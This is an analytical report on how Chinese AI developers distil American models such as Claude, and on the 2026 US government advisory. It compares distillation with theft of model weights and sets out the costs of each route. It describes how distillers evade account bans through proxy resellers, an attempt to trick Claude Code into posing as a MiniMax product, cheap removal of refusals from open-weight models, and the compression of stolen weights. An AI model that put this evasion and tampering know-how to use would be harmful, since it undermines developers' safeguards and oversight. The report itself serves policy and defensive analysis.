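Anthropic competes with all these companies, and it used the February announcement to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported. It hasn't published the underlying records. Still, it named the companies and explained how it identified them, and Google and OpenAI reported similar activity on their own systems.

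### How distillers get access

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China, so Chinese developers often go through proxy resellers. According to CNAS, a reseller acquires accounts in bulk, forwards its customers' prompts through servers elsewhere, and replaces accounts as fast as the American company bans them. One large reseller lists the cost of bans among its ordinary operating expenses.

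Many of the resellers' customers just want help with code or a translation from a model they can't otherwise use. One seller of access to Claude on a Chinese shopping platform has made more than 50,000 sales. These ordinary customers keep the resellers in business, and their traffic hides the distillers' queries.

Distillers can also hide behind legitimate intermediaries. Some American services send each request to whichever model suits it best, and the model's developer may see only the service's credentials. Cloud companies such as Amazon also sell access to Claude, and Amazon promises customers that it won't share their prompts with the model's developer. If a distiller spreads requests across several of these routes, each company sees only part of the campaign.

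A reseller can hide everything except the prompt, which the model has to process. Anthropic therefore looks for tens of thousands of variations on one request that come from hundreds of accounts and target the same narrow skill.

The published totals are uncertain. They cover only detected campaigns, so the real volume is probably larger. On the other hand, Anthropic found distillation mixed with unrelated requests on the resellers' networks, and it doesn't explain how it separated the two when counting.

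### The government's advisory and its dates

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI) of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

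The agencies gave some new details, saying that the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, switched automatically to another access route when one was blocked, and checked the quality of answers in case an American company had started deliberately degrading them. MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to develop its own software, and tried to trick it into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

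The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the release dates recorded by Epoch AI don't fit that timeline.

| Release date | DeepSeek's models | Some of the alleged teachers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | V3 | |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | |
| 24 February 2025 | | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| 28 May 2025 | R1, updated | |
| 9 July 2025 | | Grok 4 |
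| 7 August 2025 | | GPT-5 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | |
| 29 September 2025 | | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | |

At least eight of the 12 alleged teachers came out after the original R1. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, didn't exist in mid-2025, when this work supposedly ended. The list also leaves out the obvious candidate, o1, an OpenAI reasoning model that customers could already use while DeepSeek was building R1.

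The agencies may have meant the later versions of V3 that DeepSeek released, since V3.2 came out late enough to have been trained on outputs from every model on the list. In that case, their end date is wrong but the rest could be true. The list would then provide very little information about R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous and started the argument.

The list of Moonshot's teacher models also oddly includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, so using it requires no fraudulent account. These mistakes make the agencies' lists unreliable for working out which American model contributed to which Chinese one. The accusations could still be true, and the agencies may have good evidence that they can't publish.

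### What the Chinese side says

China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that the ministry called distillation a neutral technique used worldwide, including by American companies, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese firms. The ministry had said in July that many American companies distil Chinese models. Chen and Li complain that the agencies offered no evidence.

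The officials were a little more accommodating in private. A US official told Reuters that at a July meeting in Chengdu, Chinese regulators said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing concrete. The same report, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), has some of the best evidence in the dispute because it comes from the Chinese side. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry.

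Some researchers have openly described training on the output of OpenAI's models. In November 2024 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a large Qwen model. In April 2025 Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a team can pay once for an expensive answer to a hard question and then train on it as often as it likes.

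These papers clearly show that Chinese developers train on American models' answers. But the projects they describe are about a thousandth the size of the campaign Anthropic attributed to MiniMax, so they can't confirm extraction on that scale. The Shanghai team itself warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

### How much data is that?

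Anthropic reported the number of exchanges, not the number of tokens a developer could train on. In Interconnects, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together got roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. The total depends on the length of the exchanges, which Anthropic hasn't disclosed. If the average answer had 1,000 tokens, the two companies got about 16 billion.

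Olmo 3's dataset for supervised fine-tuning had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks a set ten times larger would be quite reasonable. On his assumption, the two companies collected enough for a very large fine-tuning set. He calls it a substantial amount that "could meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. But if the companies used Claude for data cleaning, much of it may never have become training text.

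CNAS cites an estimate that R1's fine-tuning data came to 6.4 billion tokens, and says the extracted tokens would exceed this "by orders of magnitude" even if the three companies split them. An equal share would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as much, which is about one order of magnitude.

On Lambert's assumption, MiniMax got 130 to 325 billion tokens, Moonshot 34 to 85 billion, and DeepSeek only 1.5 to 3.8 billion. Lambert thought DeepSeek's share was too small to matter much and suspected that a small team had collected it without much of the company knowing.

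### How far behind are the Chinese models?

If distillation explains the progress of Chinese companies, it should help explain how closely they follow American companies. Researchers measure the capability lag by how long ago the best American model reached the best Chinese model's current level. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

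Epoch AI's newer comparison, which covers January to May 2026, found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four months behind closed models on average. The highest-scoring open model in the data was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, though the lag of open models isn't quite the same as the lag of Chinese ones.

The US government's testing centre, CAISI, estimated a longer lag in the same spring, about eight months for DeepSeek V4. Its nine benchmarks included two that developers couldn't have trained on, which may partly explain the difference. Lambert thinks Chinese companies' approach to benchmarks makes them look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are.

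Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that China had caught up. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* reports that only two American models, both very new, scored higher in a ranking by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

K3 was only a few weeks behind on some tests, but the lag was much larger in hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested K3 together and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On one benchmark, a model has to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The strongest American models gained full control in 20 of 41 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average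 and the American models to step 28.5.

### Why the scores can't settle the cause

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor results in hacking. This is plausible because American companies train the public versions of their models to refuse hacking requests, and a distiller can't learn from an attack that the teacher model won't write. But Moonshot may also have focused on coding and office work because customers pay for those, which would lead to the same scores.

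CNAS found this problem in the results of Chinese models generally. They come close to American models on benchmarks of science and software engineering but fall further behind on abstract puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI. Distillation could cause this gap, since technical skills may be easier to extract, but so could a sensible decision to put limited resources into useful skills. Outsiders lack the models and data needed to tell the two explanations apart. Even a good experiment would soon be out of date, because distillers keep finding new uses for a teacher model.

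The size of the lag is also weak evidence of how much of a rival's progress came from distillation. A distiller will usually be some months behind because it has to wait for the teacher's release, collect answers and train on them, but so will a company that reads the leader's papers, hires good people and works out the rest for itself.

### The "core" of the strategy, or a supplement?

The three agencies, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. Scale and sophistication are strong signs of how much the companies wanted the data, but they are poor evidence of how much their models improved. A US official went further and told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people who know the Chinese companies' operations disagreed,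 saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Toner told the Senate that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason for rivals' progress. Lambert doesn't think it is crucial to the quality of Chinese companies' post-training, and doubts that anyone could easily measure how many months it takes off their lag. He says it can bring very large gains in a skill for which a company has no training programme of its own. In early 2026 that applied to agentic work, at which Claude was unusually good. Lambert expected this advantage to fade within months as other models caught up, as they already had in mathematics.

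Anthropic's figures allow a rough check that neither side has made. If distillation were the core of these companies' success, the companies that distilled the most should tend to have the best models. MiniMax accounted for nearly 80% of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, and DeepSeek for about 1%. Two months later, CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested. This is only weak evidence against the agencies' view, because the companies differ in talent and chips, DeepSeek may have distilled GPT or Gemini on a scale that nobody has published, and it could learn second-hand from other Chinese models.

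CNAS, however, has some evidence that Chinese companies depend on distillation. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, has said that Chinese AI companies must "break free from their reliance on shortcuts". China also lacks a developed industry of firms like Scale AI, which pay experts to write training data for American developers, and CNAS infers that Chinese companies may get such data from American models instead. Beren Millidge, the Zyphra researcher, agrees that they do but thinks the reason is price, since China has plenty of experts who could write the same material. If Millidge is right, Chinese companies depend on distillation now but could replace it fairly quickly, at some expense.

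On balance, the word "core" goes well beyond the published evidence. Distillation has probably improved the companies' post-training, especially in agentic coding, and saved them work. It doesn't explain their base models, reinforcement learning or engineering.

### Did Claude Fable 5 shape Kimi K3?

The sharpest dispute is over Moonshot's K3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On 22 July 2026, less than a week after K3's release, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Fable, then Anthropic's strongest public model. He presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Kratsios also accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. If that is true, the chips are another possible explanation for K3's strength.

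Randy Xian, who works at Moonshot, replied sarcastically that since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, Moonshot must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes him and several AI experts who called the accusation political or reckless and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs.

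Xian's dates are misleading. Axios says Fable arrived in June, and Anthropic launched it on the 9th. US export controls then cut off foreign users for a time, and Fable reportedly returned on 1 July. Moonshot therefore had at most about five weeks with Fable, minus any time it lost to the interruption.

Five weeks is far too short to build a model of K3's size, so Fable can't have contributed to most of K3's pre-training. It is long enough to collect Fable's answers and add a last round of fine-tuning, since MiniMax needed only a day to redirect its traffic to a new Claude model. But reinforcement learning normally comes after fine-tuning and takes a long time, so Fable probably came too late to matter much, as Lambert also thinks.

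In September the agencies repeated the charge and wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable data to train K3. They may well know that Moonshot collected the data, but that wouldn't show that the data made K3 much better. If Moonshot was collecting Fable's answers in July, it could just as well have wanted them for its next model. K3 is much more likely to have been trained on answers from older versions of Claude, since Anthropic had already reported 3.4 million exchanges by February, five months before K3 came out.

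### The delays of November 2026

A direct way to find out how much a company depends on distillation is to block its distillation. This may have begun in autumn 2026, as OpenAI and Anthropic got better at blocking distillers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but hadn't done so by the 26th. A person familiar with the matter said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Millidge had predicted in June that losing access to American models wouldn't slow Chinese companies much.

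At almost the same time, on 19 November, a US rule came into force that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres. The same person said that the rule could push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Any delay at a Chinese company could now come from the lack of chips, the lack of Claude's answers or both.

The timing is slight evidence that the safeguards contributed to the delay. The rule took effect with only a week and a half of November left, so Z.AI must already have been behind schedule for its November release to end up months late. But GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the previous model, and very large training runs are often delayed for other reasons. The account also rests on one anonymous source, who said only that the safeguards were partly to blame.

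Z.AI didn't stop either. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says GLM-5.4 matches models three or four times its size. Before the chip rule, Z.AI had still hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year. If the safeguards caused all of that first delay, they set the company back a month or two.

Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. This is a forecast, so it can't show what effect safeguards have had so far. It does suggest that Moonshot worries most about losing chips, even though it has to get past the same safeguards as Z.AI.

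## What does a thief of the weights get that a distiller does not?

The safeguards that may have slowed Z.AI in late 2026 could work only because a distiller has to keep querying the model. Someone who holds the weights can generate unlimited answers on private machines and do things to the model that no customer can. But distillation has some advantages over theft, and a large AI company may well prefer it.

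There is little direct evidence about stolen models. In the 2024 interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo described two leaks of capable models, and neither resembled a break-in. Meta was giving its first Llama model to almost anyone who asked when somebody posted the file online in 2023. In 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers posted Miqu, a model that the French company had shared fairly freely with its clients. Open-weight models provide better evidence, because anyone who downloads one can do with it what a thief could do with a stolen file.

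### Skills nobody asked about, and models nobody can buy

A student model learns mainly what its developer thought to ask the teacher. The prompts that Anthropic traced to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax covered a few subjects, mostly related to coding, reasoning and tool use. A stolen copy of Claude would have had all of Claude's skills, including any that Anthropic's staff hadn't noticed yet.

Stealing the weights would also have brought abilities that Anthropic doesn't sell. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 and the strongest American models on turning known Chrome flaws into working attacks, after switching off the American models' system-level safeguards. The American models averaged 76% and K3 scored 32%, according to The Decoder. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that screen requests, to block advanced hacking queries. Ordinary customers would therefore struggle to get that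 level of help, while a thief would get the model without the classifiers.

Followers' models may also have weaknesses that few people check for, whereas a stolen copy would have only the weaknesses of the original. *How far behind are open models* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. The open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. This is probably because developers train, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests, though faulty hosting may also have lowered some of the open models' scores on the private tests.

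A distiller also has to wait until a model is on sale. Lambert notes in Interconnects that frontier developers keep some models in-house, for instance to generate training data. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, sees real value in stealing such a model if it speeds up AI research. In Banerjee's example, OpenAI has an internal model that makes its research five times as fast. A lagging country that stole the weights could speed up its own research in the same way before the model went on sale.

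### Use without supervision or refusals

Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorists' misuse of AI, points out that a developer can update, restrict or withdraw a model that it hosts, and can see who is using it for what. Nobody can recall a file that other people have copied. Monitoring, classifiers and account bans all depend on control over access, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

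This freedom from supervision gives a thief less of an advantage over distillers than over ordinary customers. A distiller's student also runs on private machines, where no American company can monitor it or switch it off. The teacher's developer can interfere only while the distiller is collecting answers. The thief's advantage is that he can run the original model unsupervised, while the student may lack some of the original's most dangerous abilities.

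The refusals that developers train into a model offer little protection once someone has the weights. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tampered with 21 open-weight models in nine ways, then scored how fully each model complied with harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted only attempts that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering, including five to which other researchers had added special defences.

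Most of these models were small, but greater size doesn't seem to protect a model much. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, including one in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters for under $200 of computing. *Automated draft from LLL*, a short summary of a more recent evaluation, reports that a tester spent under $500 and about ten hours reducing the refusals of Moonshot's much stronger Kimi K2.5 from 100% to 5%, and that the model kept its core capabilities.

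Heavy tampering can damage a model. When Hossain's team removed their limit on how much capability a model could lose, some models complied more with harmful requests but may have become too weak to give much practical help. A developer could also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start, so that removing its refusals would give a thief less. *TamperBench* mostly does not cover that approach.

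Customers can sometimes remove safety training too. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes another experiment, in which Zhan and colleagues removed it from a closed model through a service that let customers fine-tune the model. But the developer can monitor or close such a service, and it has no such control over a stolen copy.

### A better starting point and a better teacher

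A thief can keep training the stolen model, as Toner told the senators. The stolen weights already contain the results of the developer's pre-training and reinforcement learning. A distiller has to do both for its own model or start from someone else's open model. A thief could begin further reinforcement learning with a model that already solves many of the hardest problems.

A rival with a good training programme might want the stolen model mainly as a teacher. Whoever holds the weights can see the model's complete reasoning traces, its activations and the probability it assigns to every possible token. These make on-policy distillation practical. They also transfer behaviour that text mostly does not, such as the trigger-word refusals in the experiments by Mansurov's team.

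Full access to a teacher model doesn't guarantee a good result, as Xiaomi's trouble with a stronger outside teacher showed. A thief who had the same problem could still train on the teacher's text, and generate as much of it as the available chips allowed.

### Why similar sizes don't mean similar contents

Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude. A token of English text averages about four characters, which take up four bytes:

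$$150\text{ to }400\text{ billion tokens}\times 4\text{ bytes} = 0.6\text{ to }1.6\text{ terabytes}$$

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights are a download of about 1.56 terabytes, according to Forkast. So the two companies may have collected nearly as many bytes of answers as a large weight file contains, though those answers don't necessarily hold as much information as a model does.

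For one thing, most of the bytes in a text tell a student very little, because it could have predicted them. Take the model that continues "The cat sat on the" with "mat" 86.7% of the time, "sofa" 11.7% and "roof" 1.6%. The average information in its choice, in bits, is

$$-\sum_i q_i\log_2 q_i \approx 0.64$$

But each token takes four bytes, or 32 bits, to store. If each of the 400 billion tokens collected carried 0.64 bits of information, together they would contain about 32 gigabytes, a fiftieth of their size on disk. The actual information per token varies with the text, and nobody outside these companies can calculate it for their data.

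Weight files also contain redundant data. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a small Qwen model to 1.15 bits per weight, then trained it further on 1 billion tokens to restore its performance. Its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by only 1.6%. If K3 could be compressed as much, its file would shrink to about 0.4 terabytes.

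The same experiment suggests that the training repaired an ability the weights already held, rather than creating it. The repair used a billion tokens, only about 0.01% as many as Alibaba had used to pre-train the model. When Brown and colleagues gave the same training to a network with random weights, it did no better than guessing.

A random network would learn much more from 400 billion tokens than one did from 1 billion. But DeepSeek pre-trained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion, so even the upper estimate is less than 3% of what DeepSeek used for that stage alone, and the distiller has to supply the rest.

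The answers also record only what Claude wrote in response to particular prompts, while the weights determine what it would write in response to any prompt. Similarly, someone with a chess program can reproduce its games and generate as many new ones as they like, but someone with only a collection of those games still has to build a program that plays as well.

### What the file doesn't include

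A thief still needs computing power to run the model and must know its architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together. In 2024, RAND saw neither as much of an obstacle. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights file.

This is less true for a small group with a model from 2026. K3's weights alone would fill 20 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, a common size. The group would also need suitable software. When Moonshot published K3's weights, it released a technical report and recommended three programs for running the model, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A thief gets no such help without also stealing the developer's software and documents.

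Selling access to a stolen model would be harder still. Banerjee argues that a state like Russia couldn't match OpenAI's prices because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. Chinese developers have more chips than Russia but far fewer than their American rivals, so even with stolen weights they would be short of computing power for customers and experiments.

The weights file also doesn't show how to build the next model, because it reveals the architecture but little about the training methods. Banerjee adds that an attacker skilled enough to reach the weights has probably stolen many of the methods already. A model trained on its developer's internal documents might also reveal some of those documents when asked.

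### How quickly stolen weights lose their value

A stolen model doesn't get better after the theft unless the thief improves it. Meanwhile, the best models have gained about 14 points a year on the Capabilities Index since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. For many thieves, it matters more that open models soon reach the stolen model's level, and anyone can download those for free. The next table combines the results of *How far behind are open models* and UK AISI with two from Epoch AI. The newer of those two appears in *Open-weight models*, a list of Epoch AI's research.

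| What the researchers compared | How far open models trailed closed ones |
|---|---|
| General capability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Hacking, July 2026 (UK AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| Benchmarks with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| Benchmarks with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

Suppose open models take six months to match a new closed model. A thief who copies the closed model on the day of its release and needs a month to get it running then has a better model than the open ones for five months. If the thief copies it four months before its release, the advantage lasts nine months.

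But the lags in the table measure the age of closed models that open ones have now matched, while a thief would want to know how long today's best model will stay ahead. UK AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If open models take longer than before to do so, a stolen copy of either model would keep its value for longer.

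Nevo thought that how much value a stolen model loses over time depends on what the thief wants. A country competing to have the best models would find that it becomes outdated, though Nevo said in 2024 that it might still bring "years of advantage". That estimate now looks too high for a model already on sale. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and countries with no AI industry can download the Chinese models.

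Nevo worried more about someone using a model "to do something terrible", and a stolen copy can be used that way for as long as it exists, even after better models come out. But once a free model has the same ability, an attacker gains little by stealing the old one. The months before then still matter, and UK AISI describes them as time for defenders to prepare.

A thief also risks discovery. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any model it suspects of being a copy. Brown and colleagues found that hidden marks in the weights were a cheap and fairly robust way to trace a stolen file. Both methods require some access to the suspected copy, so a company that sells the model is more likely to be caught than an intelligence agency that uses it in private. Discovery could cause a diplomatic row, and the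 victim would probably tighten its security before anyone could try again.

### What distillation offers instead

Distillation is easy to repeat. According to Anthropic, MiniMax switched to distilling a new Claude model within a day. A thief who wants the new model has to break in again. When models become outdated within months, a dependable supply of answers from each new model can be worth more to a developer than a perfect copy of one.

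A rival can also train a model of any size or design on Claude's answers, including one it is already building to suit its own chips and software. A stolen model has the size and design that suited its original developer, though the thief could use it as a teacher to train a different model.

A distiller can also deny more than a thief can. Chinese models sometimes claim to be Claude, which Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, attributes to fine-tuning on text that contains such phrases. This suggests distillation, but the text could have come from the public internet or from another open model that had learned from Claude. If the weights had been stolen, investigators could compare the stolen file with the original number by number. Collecting Claude's answers is harder to deny than their effect on the finished model, since Anthropic says it traced some of the accounts involved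 to specific researchers.

A distiller also faces less legal risk than a thief, at least in the United States. Sokhansanj argues that copyright doesn't protect answers that no human wrote, and that distillation doesn't by itself copy a patented method. Trade-secret law protects only information that its owner keeps secret, and any customer can obtain the answers. The most likely charge is computer fraud, for using false accounts to get around a ban. Elon Musk even acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. By contrast, Linwei Ding, whose case Toner described to the senators, was convicted in January 2026 after taking confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips. His was the first conviction under the Economic Espionage Act to involve AI.

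Sokhansanj thinks a trade-secret case against distillers would be stronger if they had obtained complete hidden reasoning traces, but sees no evidence that they have. Lambert writes that distillers do get reasoning out of the APIs by working around the intended behaviour. If he is right, they are in more legal danger than Sokhansanj suggests.

### Who gains most from each route

Rival developers gain most from distillation. They have the base models, chips and staff to improve their products using another model's answers, and they need fresh answers every few months. A stolen copy of a model already on sale would put them only some months ahead, and they would have to hide it from customers and courts. They would be much more tempted to steal an unreleased model far ahead of their own.

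States have the most to gain from theft. The strongest intelligence agencies have the skills to attempt it, and can use a stolen model in private for hacking or surveillance, including for tasks that the public version refuses. They may also want to know what an unreleased model can do. A state without a large AI industry would get little from distillation, because it has no strong student model to train. If a state does have such an industry, its developers could use the stolen model as a teacher.

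An insider may be able to steal the weights more easily than any outside hacker but have no hardware to run them on. That person could publish them for ideological reasons or look for a buyer. Banerjee thinks another state might pay more than $100 million, but doubts that the weights are worth that much when open models are only a few months behind.

Criminals would benefit greatly from a stolen model because they could use it without training anything, but they are less able than states to steal one or to run one as large as K3. They would gain almost nothing from distilling a model themselves, but they can use open models from companies that have distilled. K3's weights have been free to download since 27 July 2026. In the tests by UK AISI and CAISI, K3 completed the simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't prevent the attempts.

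## What do distillation, theft and independent training each cost?

A rival developer can probably buy another model's answers for a few million dollars, but turning them into a good model costs far more. Independent training at the frontier costs billions of dollars a year. The cost of stealing the weights depends mainly on how well the victim guards them.

### The price of the answers

Lambert's estimate in Interconnects was that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude. Suppose they paid $15 per million tokens:

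$$150{,}000\times\$15=\$2.25\text{ million}\qquad\qquad 400{,}000\times\$15=\$6\text{ million}$$

Nobody has published what the companies actually paid. Prices differ between models, and providers usually charge less for input (the prompt and any accompanying documents or code) than for output. In agentic work, most tokens may be input, because the agent rereads much of its earlier work at every step. The table assumes that input costs $3 per million tokens.

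| Assumption | Average price per million | 150 billion tokens | 400 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output only, at $15 | $15 | $2.3 million | $6 million |
| Four fifths input, one fifth output | $5.40 | $0.8 million | $2.2 million |
| Output only, from a model five times as expensive | $75 | $11.3 million | $30 million |

The number of tokens is just as uncertain. If the average exchange had 1,000 tokens instead of Lambert's 10,000 to 25,000, the bill at $15 would be only about $250,000.

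Some of the accused companies bought shared subscriptions in bulk, which can lower the price further. A subscriber pays a flat monthly fee, so extra tokens cost nothing until the account reaches its limit. The NSA, CISA and FBI therefore advise American companies to look for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage.

But bans reduce this saving. Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in the campaigns it reported in February 2026. Lambert's estimate works out at 6 to 17 million tokens per account, which would cost roughly $90 to $250 at $15 per million. If each account had been a $200 subscription that Anthropic closed within a month, the companies would have paid $4.8 million, about as much as at the ordinary price. Subscriptions save much money only if the accounts cost less or last longer.

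### What a distiller still has to pay for

MiniMax's share of those tokens would have cost about $2 million to $5 million at $15 per million. MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development in the year to September 2025, so the answers would have added no more than about 3% to that bill.

The $141 million comes from documents that MiniMax published when it listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu (2026) used it in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI study that estimates how much of a developer's computing budget goes to final training runs, which produce the released models. The study also covers Z.ai, which listed the same month, and OpenAI.

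| Company | Period | Spending on R&D computing | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $27 million |

The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data and models they never released. The two Chinese companies reported their own totals, but OpenAI's total and all the shares are estimates with wide margins of error.

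A distiller could in principle skip many of these experiments, because the leader has already found out what works. Denain and Wu reasoned that final runs should then take up a larger share of the distiller's spending. MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's, but Z.ai's is not much higher than OpenAI's. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on Hailuo, its family of video models. Without Hailuo's training runs, the share drops to about 12%. That estimate is too low, because Denain and Wu couldn't remove Hailuo's experiments from the total. They call the evidence inconclusive.

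Even a distiller that starts from a free open model has to pay for reinforcement learning, experiments and staff. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn $100,000 to $200,000 a year at DeepSeek and around $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic. Twenty people at DeepSeek's rates would cost $2 million to $4 million a year, about as much as the tokens.

Lambert also points out that a company pays for an API as it goes, whereas a research cluster requires a very large financial commitment in advance. A developer using distillation can try a small batch of answers, see whether its model improves, and stop if it doesn't.

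### Training without a teacher

Keeping up with the leaders independently costs far more. OpenAI's spending on R&D computing was on course to reach about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training that year, according to press reports compiled by Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, though that includes the cost of serving customers. A company that wanted its own one-gigawatt data centre would need another $38 billion up front.

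The final training runs cost much less. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's estimates, which put the most expensive run now at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4's in 2023. These estimates spread the cost of the chips over their working life. A company that had to buy all its chips for one run would need much more cash.

Staff add a lot to the cost of training a model independently. An older Epoch AI study of models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra attributed 29 to 49% of development costs to research staff and most of the rest to hardware.

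A developer that doesn't distill must also find another source for the training data that a distiller gets from its teacher. American companies pay data vendors millions of dollars for such data. An essay about a visit to Chinese laboratories, published in Interconnected, a newsletter unrelated to Lambert's, reports that one team had tried local data vendors and found their work too poor to use. The essay argues that independent companies such as Moonshot and MiniMax depend on distillation most, because ByteDance, Xiaomi and other large technology firms can use data from their own products. Like Millidge, it predicts that losing access to American models would be only a "temporary setback".

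### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of about $5.6 million for training V3, the model from which it built R1, makes independent training look almost as cheap as distillation. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying 2.79 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure covers V3's final training run and, as DeepSeek stated, leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out staff costs and the reinforcement learning that later produced R1.

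The number is plausible for what it covers. Denain and Wu convert computing into money with this formula:

$$\text{cost}=\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak operations per second}\times\text{utilisation}\times3600}\times\text{price per chip-hour}$$

DeepSeek trained V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, or about $3.3\times10^{24}$ operations. DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic for much of the work, for which Denain and Wu assume a peak of $1.5\times10^{15}$ operations per second per chip. If each chip achieves a quarter of that and costs $2 an hour, the run costs $4.8 million. Denain and Wu's ranges for utilisation and price give a cost between $2.6 million and $12 million.

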